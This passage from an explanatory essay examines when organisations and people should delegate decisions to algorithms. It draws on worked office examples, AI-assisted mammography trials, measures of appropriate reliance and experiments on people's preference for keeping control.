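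They also consider a company that wants people to delegate to its machine as often as possible. In some settings, the company can build a machine that people are right to use for every case if it is the only one they have, even though a more specialised machine would have served them better. Their loss can be arbitrarily large. A high delegation rate is therefore a poor goal for a designer, even when every user delegates sensibly.

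### Effort changes when the algorithm does

The office measured its staff's accuracy at one point in time, and it may change once an algorithm arrives. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an organisation that has to pick a project. An AI with the final say finds the organisation's best project with probability E. A worker also looks, and the organisation uses the worker's choice if the AI finds nothing. The worker prefers a slightly different project, whose value to the organisation is a fraction α of the best project's value.

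The worker's effort is wasted whenever the AI succeeds, so a better AI leads to less effort. In the simplest version of the model, the worker finds a project with probability 1 − E. As a share of the best project's value, the organisation can expect

E + (1 − E)² × α

If α = 0.8, the organisation gets 0.8 with no AI. With an AI that succeeds half the time, it gets only 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.7. The AI has to succeed 75% of the time for the organisation to get 0.8 again. The exact figures depend on a convenient assumption about effort, under which a worker without AI always finds a project. Still, the model shows how an organisation could rationally choose a less reliable AI than it could have, to keep its people working.

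*Who Should Do What?*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, builds the same problem into the delegation rule. A coordinator sends each task to the AI, to a person, or to the AI with a person reviewing, and people adjust their effort to the AI's accuracy. The paper looks for an equilibrium, in which the task assignment and people's effort are each the best response to the other, so the best share has to be worked out together with the effort. Employers and workers may want different levels of effort. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the firm pays to deploy the AI and so wants more effort than the worker chooses to give, including when the worker would stop altogether.

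*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, provides some evidence of this in practice. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans that an AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Normal scans are probably quicker to read anyway, so the AI's label may explain only part of the gap.

These models mostly concern people and AI working on the same decision. If the office hands type A entirely to the algorithm and shows its staff no recommendations on type B, the staff have no recommendation to rely on and less reason to put in less effort. This is a reason to assign each type of case entirely to the algorithm or to staff, instead of having people review everything.

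### When the person knows more but wants something else

People often know things about a case that the algorithm doesn't. Their aims may also differ from the organisation's, so the expected loss in the rule has to be the organisation's loss. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, works out when an organisation does better by letting such a person decide. Xu's motivating case is a child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. The service automatically accepts reports with very high scores, and a social worker decides the rest.

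Suppose the service wants to investigate whenever the probability of maltreatment is above 30%. The social worker, for whom investigations are a burden, would investigate only above 50%. The algorithm estimates the probability for one report at 40%. If the worker's own knowledge would move that to 20% or 60%, the service should let them decide, because it would agree with their decision in both cases. If their knowledge would move it only to 35% or 45%, the worker would not investigate in either case, but the service would want to in both, so it should act on the score and investigate.

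In general, the organisation gains from passing the decision to the person only if the person's information could lead them to either choice, and the organisation would make the same choice with that information. The information has to be strong enough to outweigh the difference in aims. A rule requiring a human in the loop for every case can therefore make decisions worse than having no human at all, as it would for the report at 35% or 45%.

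### How much attention a mammogram needs

Breast screening is a good test of the rule because the answer usually becomes known from whether doctors diagnose cancer in the following year or two. Fewer than 1% of scans show cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on healthy women. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every scan.

The best evidence for using AI here comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, whose latest results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, with AI support (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). In the comparison group, two radiologists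 read every scan without AI.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading and no significant rise in false alarms. Some cancers appear between screenings, often because screening missed them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

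In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every scan, so the delegation rate was 0%. The AI was used to decide which scans got a second reading. The delegation rule applies to that choice too, since a second reading is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. But the trial can't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk scans.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, estimated this from 114,229 past scans at one American centre. They ranked the scans with Mirai, an open-source AI, and counted the cancers in the scans that radiologists would have skipped at each cut-off. Radiologists had missed some of these cancers anyway, so skipping the scans would have lost only the cancers they had caught. The last column below, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how many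 more scans are skipped for each additional cancer lost, compared with the row above.

| Scans skipped | Cancers among them | Of these, caught by radiologists | Extra scans skipped per extra caught cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 5,600 |
| 21% | 17 | 11 | 1,400 |
| 36% | 49 | 30 | 900 |
| 50% | 98 | 56 | 600 |
| 75% | 223 | 141 | 340 |
| 90% | 392 | 269 | 140 |

To use the last column, a clinic must decide how many readings it is willing to do to find one more cancer. If its answer is 500, it should skip no more than about 50% of scans, because beyond that point it saves only about 340 readings for each additional cancer it misses. If it used the average instead, it would skip too many, because skipping 75% misses one cancer for every 600 scans skipped, which seems acceptable to a clinic with a threshold of 500.

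Two other effects would push the best share up. Radiologists wrongly recalled 5,803 healthy women whose scans fall in the lowest 75%, and skipping those scans would have spared them further tests. Radiologists with fewer scans to read might also find more of the cancers they now miss. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that if radiologists found 30% of the cancers they now miss in the remaining scans, skipping 36% of scans would cause no additional missed cancers overall, while skipping 75% would still cause 121. The 30% is an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure.

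OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises a trial in Córdoba, Spain, that went further than the Swedish one by letting the AI clear low-risk scans alone. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The researchers compared this strategy with standard double reading for each of 31,301 women. The AI cleared 19,917 scans, a delegation rate of 64%. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, against 198 for standard reading, but it recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, an increase above the trial's limit.

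The 30 additional cancers must have come from the scans that radiologists read with AI support, so they don't show that leaving other scans unread is a good idea. Skipping scans missed 11 cancers that standard reading had found, about one for every 1,800 scans. In the American data, skipping a similar share missed about one for every 700, though the women, the radiologists and the AI were all different. To find out whether skipping was worthwhile, the researchers would have needed a third strategy in which radiologists read every scan with AI support. The German study also lacks this comparison. It estimates that if the 57% of scans tagged as normal had gone unread, screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without AI.

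The AI's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, presents the Spanish result more favourably. Its *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with the AI to 54 missed without it, but the 11 includes only cancers in unread scans. Radiologists using the AI missed another 13 that standard reading found, so the fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy. The company also says that neither the system's US clearance nor its European certificate covers leaving scans unread.

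The Spanish trial couldn't count cancers that both strategies missed and that appeared later. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 such cancers and found that 19 had AI scores of 1 to 7, the range that went unread in Córdoba. For 12 of the 19, radiologists who knew about the cancer still judged the original scan normal, so reading those scans would probably not have helped.

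The best share worked out from old scans may not be the best share at a new clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its screening AI at 12 UK sites, the new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. A clinic that kept the old threshold could end up skipping a different share of its scans, with a different number of cancers among them.

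## Testing whether people hand over the right cases

The office with 1,000 cases does best when it hands over the 700 type A cases, a delegation rate of 70%. A monthly report would show the rate but not which cases were handed over. Three teams would all have a rate of 70% if one handed over all 700 type A cases, another picked 700 cases at random, and the third handed over all 300 type B cases and 400 of type A.

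| Cases the team hands over | Algorithm right | Person right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 type A | 665 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 905 (90.5%) |
| 700 at random (on average) | 591.5 of 700 | 250.5 of 300 | 842 (84.2%) |
| 300 type B and 400 type A | 560 of 700 | 255 of 300 | 815 (81.5%) |

The team in the bottom row gets fewer cases right than the algorithm alone (845) or the person alone (835). It may have handed over the cases staff find hardest, which sounds sensible. But staff are right on 85% of type A cases and 80% of type B, so that rule would hand over type B first, where the algorithm is even less accurate than staff.

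Handing over a type A case adds an average of 0.1 correct answers, while handing over a type B case loses an average of 0.2. The office can use these averages to calculate the range of possible results at any delegation rate.

| Delegation rate | Best choice of cases | Random choice | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 835 | 835 | 835 |
| 30% | 865 | 838 | 775 |
| 70% | 905 | 842 | 815 |
| 90% | 865 | 844 | 835 |
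| 100% | 845 | 845 | 845 |

If staff choose cases at random, it hardly matters how much they delegate, because going from 0% to 100% adds only ten right answers. At a rate of 70%, which cases they delegate can change the number of right answers by 90. Nor can the rate be inferred from a good result, since the office can get 865 right by handing over either 300 cases or 900.

### Separating how much people rely from how well they choose

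Most experiments on this question study advice, so they measure how often people follow a recommendation, not how often they delegate. That rate also doesn't show whether people followed the right recommendations. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of an algorithm that is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a person who follows it 70% of the time. If the person follows it exactly when it is right, every final decision is right. If every recommendation they reject is right, only 40% of final decisions are right. Someone who can't tell good recommendations from bad can expect to get 58% of decisions right. They follow 70% of the good recommendations, which makes 49% of all decisions right, and reject 30% of the bad ones, which adds another 9%.

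Opposite changes in behaviour can also have the same effect on accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow this algorithm half the time, at random, and get 50% of decisions right. The designers then add an explanation to each recommendation. With one style of explanation, people follow only 30% of recommendations, all of them correct. With another, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct too. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, although people choose which recommendations to follow as well as possible in the first and as badly as possible in the second.

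To separate the two, Schoeffer and colleagues define the quality of reliance, Q, which compares the actual accuracy with the worst and best possible for people who follow that many recommendations:

Q = (actual accuracy − worst possible) ÷ (best possible − worst possible)

For the person who gets 58% right, Q = (58 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 0.3. The Q for following at random depends on how accurate the algorithm is and how often people follow it, so it isn't always 0.5. Schoeffer and colleagues use Q to compare different experiments, but it is safer to compare people with random following in the same experiment. In one experiment they reanalyse, participants followed a 67%-accurate algorithm 86% of the time and got 61.5% right, which gives a Q of 0.29. Following the same number of recommendations at random would have got about 62.5% right.

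Q requires only the algorithm's accuracy, the final accuracy and the share of recommendations followed. It can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use each person's own decision, made before they see the recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes when one of the two is right and the other wrong:

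- The person was wrong and switches to the algorithm's right answer.
- The person was wrong and keeps their answer, which is underreliance.
- The person was right and keeps their answer.
- The person was right and switches to the algorithm's wrong answer, which is overreliance.

If the person's first decision matches the recommendation, nobody can tell from the outcome whether they relied on it, so those cases don't count. Two percentages describe the rest. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong and the algorithm was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep the right answer when they were right and the algorithm was wrong. (*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas.)

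### The measures applied to the office

Suppose the office's decisions are all yes or no, and the algorithm now only advises. Staff write down their own answer before they see the recommendation. The accuracies are the same as before, and the two sets of answers compare like this:

| | They agree | They disagree, algorithm right | They disagree, person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 560 | 105 | 35 |
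| Type B | 180 | 30 | 90 |
| All | 740 | 135 | 125 |

Where staff and the algorithm agree, they are right in 710 cases and wrong in 30. Where they disagree, staff follow the algorithm in 120 of the 140 type A cases and 60 of the 120 type B cases. Within each type, staff can't tell when the algorithm is right.

On average, staff then switch to the right answer in 105 of the 135 cases where only the algorithm was right, so their relative AI reliance is 78%. They keep the right answer in 50 of the 125 cases where only they were right, so their relative self-reliance is 40%. In total, they give 710 + 105 + 50 = 865 right answers.

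Staff who can see only a case's type could not have scored 100% on either measure. They do best by following the algorithm on every type A disagreement and no type B ones, which would score 78% and 72%. They would still follow 35 wrong recommendations and reject 30 right ones. Both percentages are calculated with hindsight, so they include mistakes that nobody could have avoided with the information available.

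Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They then divide people's shortfall into two parts.

| Quantity | Definition | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | Share of disagreements in which people go with the algorithm | 180 of 260 (69%) |
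| Baseline | Result of always following the better of the two deciders | 845 |
| Benchmark | Result of the ideal decision-maker | 905 |
| Benchmark at the same reliance level | Result of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the algorithm as often as people do | 885 |
| Reliance loss | Loss from following the algorithm too often or too rarely | 905 − 885 = 20 |
| Discrimination loss | Loss from following it in the wrong cases | 885 − 865 = 20 |

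The 885 comes from following the algorithm on all 140 type A disagreements and 40 of the type B ones. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the gap between the baseline and the benchmark. The gap here is 60, so each loss is a third of it, and staff achieved the remaining third.

A manager who only tells staff to follow the algorithm less can recover at most 20 right answers. To recover the other 20, staff would have to get better at using the difference between type A and type B.

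The distinction changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people follow the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too much, but that this caused little of the loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions.

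They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from human judgement. Choosing more carefully which cases to delegate could therefore hardly have helped, and an office whose AI is that much better than its staff may as well delegate every case.

Estimating what an ideal decision-maker would achieve is difficult when every case is different. In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues treat the outcomes in the data as if the ideal decision-maker could have predicted them, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. They report that a more cautious method supported the same conclusions.

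### What a tester has to record

Delegation is harder to test than advice because normally only one decider handles each case. The office's records contain the algorithm's decisions on the cases it received and the staff's decisions on the cases they kept, so comparing the two is misleading. When staff delegate exactly the type A cases, the algorithm is right on 95% of its cases and staff are right on 80% of theirs. A manager might conclude that staff are less accurate than the algorithm and hand over the rest, which would result in 60 fewer correct decisions.

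A tester therefore needs several things for the same set of cases:

- the right answer, from a source independent of both deciders
- the person's own decision, made before they see the algorithm's
- the algorithm's decision, including on cases that the person kept
- the decision that took effect, and who made it
- what the delegator could see when choosing, because this limits how well anyone could have chosen.

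The person's own decision is usually the one missing, since people hand cases over so that they don't have to decide them. The office could ask staff to decide a random sample of the delegated cases as well, without acting on their answers, and run the algorithm on a sample of the cases staff kept. The tester can then calculate the algorithm's advantage in each group, meaning its accuracy minus the staff's. For the three teams that hand over 700 cases, the results would be:

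| Cases the team hands over | Advantage on delegated cases | Advantage on kept cases |
|---|---|---|
| 700 type A | +10 points | −20 points |
| 700 at random | +1 point | +1 point |
| 300 type B and 400 type A | −3 points | +10 points |

If staff choose well, the advantage is clearly larger on the cases they delegate than on those they keep. (Where some mistakes are more serious than others, the tester should compare expected losses instead of accuracy.)

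The evidence is mixed on whether asking for a first decision changes the final one. In an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, some participants saw the AI's answer while classifying images, and others saw it only after giving their own. In a reanalysis, Schoeffer and colleagues found that those who answered first followed the AI less but gave less accurate final answers. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two procedures in an experiment on predicting re-arrest. Testers can check for an effect by asking for first decisions in only a random sample of cases and comparing the final decisions in those cases with the rest.

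People can also beat an algorithm by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an algorithm is right on seven questions out of ten and someone follows seven of its answers at random, they have an 18% chance of beating it. A longer test doesn't always solve this. With 100 questions, a 60%-accurate algorithm and a person who rejects five answers at random, the chance is still 31%, because only those five answers can make the person's score differ from the algorithm's. A tester should therefore count how many recommendations people rejected, or how many cases they kept, as well as the total number of cases.

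### People choosing what to hand over

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested delegation in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. Workers from an online task marketplace sorted 100 photographs, choosing among ten categories for each. Some could hand any photograph to an image-recognition AI without seeing its answer. They knew the AI's overall accuracy and earned five cents for every right answer, whether they or the AI gave it. The researchers also tested the reverse, in which the AI passed a photograph to a person whenever its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

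| Arrangement | Participants | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 149 | 71.7% |
| People could delegate to the AI | 154 | 74.0% |
| AI alone | none | 77.0% |
| AI could pass photographs to people | 146 | 87.0% |

Being able to delegate improved people's results by about two points, though this may be due to chance. They would have earned more by delegating everything. Among photographs that at least 70% of people could classify, they delegated the harder ones more often, as they should. Among photographs that fewer people could classify, difficulty did not affect how often they delegated.

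To find out why, the researchers ran a second experiment with 453 people, who also rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. A second was advised to delegate every photograph they rated below 4. In a third, photographs rated below 4 went to the AI automatically.

| Group | Delegation rate | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
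| Advised to delegate when uncertain | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Automatic delegation when uncertain | 33.5% | 77.5% |

The delegation rate more than doubled, but accuracy rose by only two to three points, and only the gain from automatic delegation was statistically significant (p = 0.048). Participants consistently delegated the photographs they felt unsure about, so reluctance to use AI doesn't explain the small gain. However, their certainty about hard photographs was almost unrelated to how hard those photographs were. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked metaknowledge, the ability to judge what they know.

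This can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings did track accuracy. In the free-choice group, people were right on 43% of the photographs they kept and rated 1, and on 87% of those they kept and rated 4. The advice also ignored which photographs the AI was likely to get wrong. Fügener and colleagues argue that delegating a task one can't do never makes the result worse. But people who gave a rating of 3 were right 68% of the time, so delegating those photographs helps only if the AI is right on more than 68% of them. Its 77% accuracy is an average over all 100 photographs and may not hold for that subset. An office that followed the same advice could hand over type B.

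Feedback didn't help either. In a later experiment with 289 people, some saw the right answer and the AI's answer after every photograph. They delegated 12.4% of the photographs and got 54.4% right, compared with 12.0% and 53.4% for those without feedback. Accuracy was far lower than in the earlier experiments, which the researchers link to a general decline in the quality of work on the platform during the pandemic. The result may therefore not apply to people who try harder.

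How much people rely on AI also varies with their decision-making habits. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked 810 volunteers to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. Participants could look at ChatGPT's answers and explanations, which were wrong for four of the ten statements. People who tend to leave decisions to others (the questionnaire calls this "buckpassing") looked at the AI's answers more often, spent less time on its explanations and reported relying on it more. People who tend to gather information carefully spent longer on the explanations.

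Those findings concern advice, and the participants rated their own reliance, so they don't show who followed the AI on the right statements. But they do give managers a reason to be careful when comparing teams, because one team may delegate more than another simply because its members dislike making decisions, even if both have the same algorithm and cases.

### How one task affects delegation on another

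An AI system that handles several kinds of work may be much better at some than at others, so choosing the right cases to delegate requires a separate judgement about each kind. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* tested whether people make such judgements. Its 240 participants did ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants either answered or let the AI answer, then saw the right answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. They chose before seeing the AI's answer, so this was delegation in the strict sense, although the paper defines the term more loosely.

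Participants delegated less on grammar, where the AI was worst, so they responded to its performance, but slowly. After each round, they changed their estimate of its performance in the right direction, but only by about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, would require. They also carried estimates from one task to the next. For every ten points higher that someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about three points higher at the start of the next.

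Suppose one person moves to travel planning from the picture questions, where they believe the AI is right 90% of the time, and another moves from grammar, where they believe it is right 30% of the time. Their first estimates of the AI's accuracy at travel planning would differ by about 18 points, even though the AI and the task are the same. In the study's model, rating the AI ten points higher raised the odds of delegating by about a fifth, and being ten points more confident in oneself lowered them by about a seventh.

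The researchers treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated, which seems too strict. A person who knows nothing else about an AI can reasonably take success on one task as some evidence of general competence, and models that are better at one task are often better at many others. The slow updating is a more serious problem for case selection, since ten rounds of being shown the right answers weren't enough to correct people's first impression.

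An earlier study involving two of the same researchers, *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), found that poor performance on one task can affect another in either direction. In the study, 611 people played farmers who had to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. They had a useful rule of thumb for one crop and had to work out their own method for the other. They could delegate either prediction to an AI, which made the best possible predictions for both crops or systematic errors on one.

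When the AI made errors on the difficult crop, people delegated the easy crop less, although the AI's predictions for it were still the best possible. When the AI made errors on the easy crop, people delegated the difficult one more. If people carried over a general impression of the AI from one crop to the other, that would explain the first result but not the second. Perhaps people who saw the AI fail at something they could do themselves came to think of it as a specialist in the other task. Whatever the reason, the results of a delegation test on one task may change once the same system takes on another.

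The rule of thumb seems to have helped people choose when to delegate. When the AI made errors on the easy crop, the people who then delegated less were those who predicted better than it did. On the difficult crop, almost nobody could predict better than the AI, but everyone delegated less after it made errors.

### Letting the algorithm choose

In Fügener and colleagues' first experiment, the combination was 13 percentage points more accurate when the AI chose which photographs to pass on than when people did. The AI's average estimated chance of being right was 76.9%, close to its actual accuracy of 77%. When people took the photographs on which the AI's confidence was low, 143 of the 146 matched or improved on the AI's result, even though most were less accurate than the AI overall. If every photograph had gone to whichever of the two could classify it correctly, 89.9% would have been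 right, so the AI's simple rule came close to the maximum.

The rule also worked when the researchers reduced the resolution of the photographs, which lowered the AI's accuracy to 54%, compared with 48% for people alone. When the AI passed the photographs on which it had the lowest confidence to people, overall accuracy reached about 63% with the best cut-off. The researchers identified that cut-off afterwards, but almost any other would also have been more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

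These results come from combining the answers of people who had classified all 100 photographs, and nobody in the experiment received only the ones the AI found hard. Hemmer and colleagues did send people such a selection, chosen by a system that also estimated how likely people were to be right. These participants were more accurate and more satisfied with the work than a comparison group who received random photographs. The researchers attribute both effects to participants' greater confidence in their own ability. But the system picked photographs that people were likely to get right, which could explain both the accuracy and the confidence without one causing the other.

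Photographs suit this arrangement because the person and the algorithm have the same information. When only a social worker knows a relevant fact, the algorithm can't use it to decide which cases to pass on. In such work it may be better to let either the algorithm or the person assign a case to the person, though neither experiment tested this.

*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* reports that a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially at making decisions. The meta-analysis was for a time the best-known summary of how people and AI perform together, but its experiments predate current AI, so it is a poor guide to what a team can achieve today. Better AI doesn't necessarily fix this underperformance, though, because it leaves people fewer mistakes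 to correct. Schoeffer and colleagues show that people who reject more than 20% of the yes-or-no recommendations of a 90%-accurate algorithm can't beat it, however well they choose which ones to reject.

In the role-switching study, people could change how the work was divided at every turn. On each move of a chess game, one partner chose which type of piece to move and the other chose the move, and the 21 players decided which role to take. Over more than 1,100 such decisions, they made weaker moves after switching roles than after keeping the same one. Players may have switched when the position was difficult, in which case the difficulty, rather than the switch, would explain the weaker moves.

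### What improves the choice of cases

The most common way to try to improve people's choices is to explain the algorithm's recommendations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment with typical results, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the researchers found no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. When the AI was wrong, people corrected it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). A measure of appropriate reliance can rise like this whenever people follow more advice and most of it is right.

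Some explanations also make people follow more wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people shown explanations with examples kept their own right answers less often than people shown no explanation. They also accepted the AI's right answers more often than people shown explanations based on features of the case. Other explanations can raise or lower how often people follow recommendations, depending on what they highlight. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people followed 59.6% of recommendations without explanations, 61.0% when explanations highlighted features relevant to the task, and 56.5% when they highlighted gendered features. Both kinds of explanation slightly lowered final accuracy.

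Measures that make people more critical tend to have the opposite drawback. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer, reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found the same with an AI that played devil's advocate, while an AI that gave direct recommendations reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. An AI in the role of "analyzer", which supported the decision without directly recommending an answer, reduced both kinds of mistake when the AI's performance was low, so people were choosing better when to rely on it, not just relying on it more or less often. It did not reduce both when the AI performed well.

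Information about the AI's accuracy is more promising. In the hotel-review experiment, Guo and colleagues found that the discrimination loss was smaller when people saw the AI's accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of the words behind its answer, while the reliance loss was similar. They suggest that explanations should help people recognise where an AI is likely to fail instead of describing how it reached its answer. In the office, staff would need to know the algorithm's accuracy on each type of case. They would also need to be shown their own accuracy on each type, because people judge their own ability poorly.

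## Checking whether the preferred algorithm decides better

In the office with 1,000 cases, staff picked the algorithm over a person in 85% of comparisons. A manager might take this as evidence that the algorithm decides well. That inference depends on three premises:

1. People choose the decision-maker they expect to do best.
2. Their expectations are accurate.
3. What is best by their standards is also best for the people the decision affects.

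If all three were true, asking people which algorithm they prefer would be a cheap substitute for checking its decisions. But each can fail while the others hold. Someone may know that the algorithm is better and still want to decide, or may trust whichever algorithm sounds surer. Someone else may correctly pick the algorithm that makes their own work easiest, at the claimants' expense. Researchers can look for all of these failures in tasks where they can check the results. (Where nobody can check, preference may have to serve as the standard itself, which is a different problem.)

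### Choosing between two AI agents

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested the first two premises together. In February and March 2026, participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions describing how they like to choose. Each participant had two agents, both running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One saw only the written instructions and the other saw only the 13 past choices. The participant picked one agent to choose from each of 13 new pairs, with real money at stake.

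Participants then made the 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use them to score the agents. An agent's score was the share of pairs in which it matched the participant's choice. This is a fair standard for an agent whose job is to act as its user would, but it doesn't measure whether the user chose wisely.

The experiment had 147 participants. The agent with past choices matched participants' decisions 75% of the time, and the agent with instructions matched them 71% of the time. Most participants (85%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but 35% ended up with the one that did worse. Nearly half of those who picked the agent with instructions would have done better with the other one.

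People mostly acted on their expectations, which were poor. Those who picked the agent with instructions expected it to do better by 7.3 percentage points, but it did worse by 4.1. They seem to have overrated their own instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, the agent scored 74%, about as well as the one that was given the choices directly. Yet only half of the participants mentioned their own ability to communicate when they explained their pick, while 77% mentioned the AI's ability.

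The 35% makes people's judgement look worse than it was, because luck played a large part. The two agents made the same prediction for 75% of the pairs, so they differed on about three pairs in 13. Based on the average scores, the agent with past choices was right on about 58% of these. If the agents differed on exactly three pairs, a participant who picked that agent would still get the lower-scoring one 38% of the time. When two algorithms are this closely matched, even a well-informed delegator can do little better than guess, and a preference for one of them is weak evidence that it is better.

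### Paying to keep control

People also keep decisions that they expect someone else to make better. In an experiment in *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately estimated both chances. Going by their own estimates, they would have earned most by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings this way. Overconfidence can't explain the gap between the two rates, because the 56.4% is already based on participants' own estimates. The gap is larger when participants are compared with people who judge the chances accurately. An earlier version of the paper attributes some of that larger gap to overconfidence and finds that 34% of it can be explained only by a wish for control.

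Whereas the partner in that experiment was a person, *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used algorithms. Participants spent 120 rounds picking one of two shapes, to win £10 in some rounds and to avoid losing £10 in others. No rule determined which shape won, so they were right half the time. In the next 120 rounds, they could hand each choice to an algorithm whose success rate and fee they could see. Delegating was the better deal in half of these rounds, but participants delegated in only 29%.

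Nearly all of their mistakes were failures to delegate. They kept the choice in about 48% of the rounds where delegating would have paid, and delegated in only 5% of the rounds where it wouldn't. They selected cases well, since about nine in ten of the rounds they delegated were ones they should have, but they wanted a large advantage before delegating. In the rounds where they could win money, they were as likely to delegate as not when the algorithm offered an expected £8.15, although they could expect only £5 by choosing for themselves. Overconfidence explains some of this, because they thought they were right 57% of the time. Even with that taken into account, they gave up £2.50 to keep control when they could win money and £3.53 when they could lose it.

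Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a similar premium when the alternative was another person. Participants stated the minimum effort the other person would have to put into a project before they would hand over control of it. At that level of effort, keeping control and delegating were equally attractive, and each amounted to a gamble with known odds. Participants later valued the same gambles with no mention of who had made the decisions. On average, they valued the gambles from delegating 16.7% more than those from keeping control, so they must have valued control itself when they set the minimum. The premium grew with the stakes and was larger when the two people's interests were more closely aligned, which suggests that people can be reluctant to delegate even to someone who shares their aims.

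Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues lean towards treating this preference for control as something participants valued rather than an error, because participants' estimates of how well they were delegating were accurate on average. They seemed to know that control was costing them money. But each person's estimate was only modestly correlated with how well they had delegated (0.38 in the rounds with losses and 0.27 in those with gains), so some participants probably didn't know how much money they were losing. The researchers also suggest that people like to choose because their own choices usually suit them better and teach them something. Neither benefit was available in a game with random shapes and no feedback, so the preference may be a habit that is sensible elsewhere but didn't help here.

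It seems reasonable to treat control as a value when delegators know what they lose by keeping it and bear that loss themselves. The argument is much weaker when the loss falls on someone else. For every 100 type A cases that staff in the office keep because they like deciding, ten more claimants get a wrong decision.

People who want to keep control hold on to some cases that the algorithm would decide better, which lowers the delegation rate. The wish for control should have much less effect on a preference between two algorithms, because choosing either one means giving up the decision. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, only 12% of participants mentioned any reason for their choice other than getting the best results.

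### Preferring an adviser who disagrees

People may also prefer an adviser for reasons other than the quality of its conclusions. Park and colleagues measured participants' values with a questionnaire and built three AI advisers that each matched those values in a different way. Suppose someone who puts friendship above achievement asks whether to go to a friend's party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation.

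| What the advisor shares with the participant | Its advice | Choices of whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | Stay home, because a friendship lasts longer if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |
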